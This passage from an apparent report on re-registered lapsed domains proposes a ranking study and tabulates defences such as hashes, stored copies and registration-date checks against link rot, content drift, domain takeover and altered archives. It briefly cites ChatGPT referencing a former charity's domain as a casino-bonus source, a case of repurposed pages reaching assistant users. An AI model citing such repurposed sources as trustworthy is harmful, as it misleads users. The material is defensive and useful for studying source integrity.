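The busy trade in lapsed domains in 2026 suggests that buyers still see value in old names. *Used domain names are valuable*, by the Dutch domain registry SIDN, draws the same conclusion from one criminal group's heavy spending on them. The rule hasn't ended the trade, but it may have reduced it, because nobody knows how many domains these buyers would have registered without the rule, and some of them want a domain for its direct visitors or its record with security filters.

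A better test would follow a random sample of re-registered domains and record how they rank for their old search terms in the months before and after the change of owner. It should cover Google and also the other search services that supply AI assistants, because Google's rules don't bind those services. Long after March 2024, ChatGPT cited a former arts charity's domain as a source on casino bonuses, which shows that such pages can still reach an assistant's users.

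### Matching defences to failures

The table shows how each defence affects the four kinds of failure, assuming people use it correctly. An altered archive here means one in which someone has changed the stored captures.

| Defence | Link rot | Content drift | Re-registered domain | Altered archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | No help | Rejects every change, including harmless ones | Rejects any replaced file | Detects changes to stored files if the hash is kept elsewhere |
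| Perceptual hash | No help | Catches visible changes | Catches careless replacements, but not designed ones | Catches visible changes to images |
| Stored copy | Prevents the loss | Prevents it | Protects files saved before the change of owner | Provides something to compare with |
| Random or delayed dump | No help | Keeps out many short-lived bad edits | No help | No help |
| Link check such as urlhealth | Finds most dead links | No help | No help once the site works again | No help |
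| Saved passage with time and hash | Preserves the evidence | Shows what changed | Shows what the old page contained | Provides something to compare with |
| Link with an archived copy | Works if a copy exists | Works if the copy has the right date | Works if the reader opens the copy | Needs a second archive |
| Registration-date check | No help | No help | Finds names bought after deletion, but misses auctions and sales | No help |
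| Search engines' rules | No help | No help | May lower the site's rank, by an unknown amount | No help |
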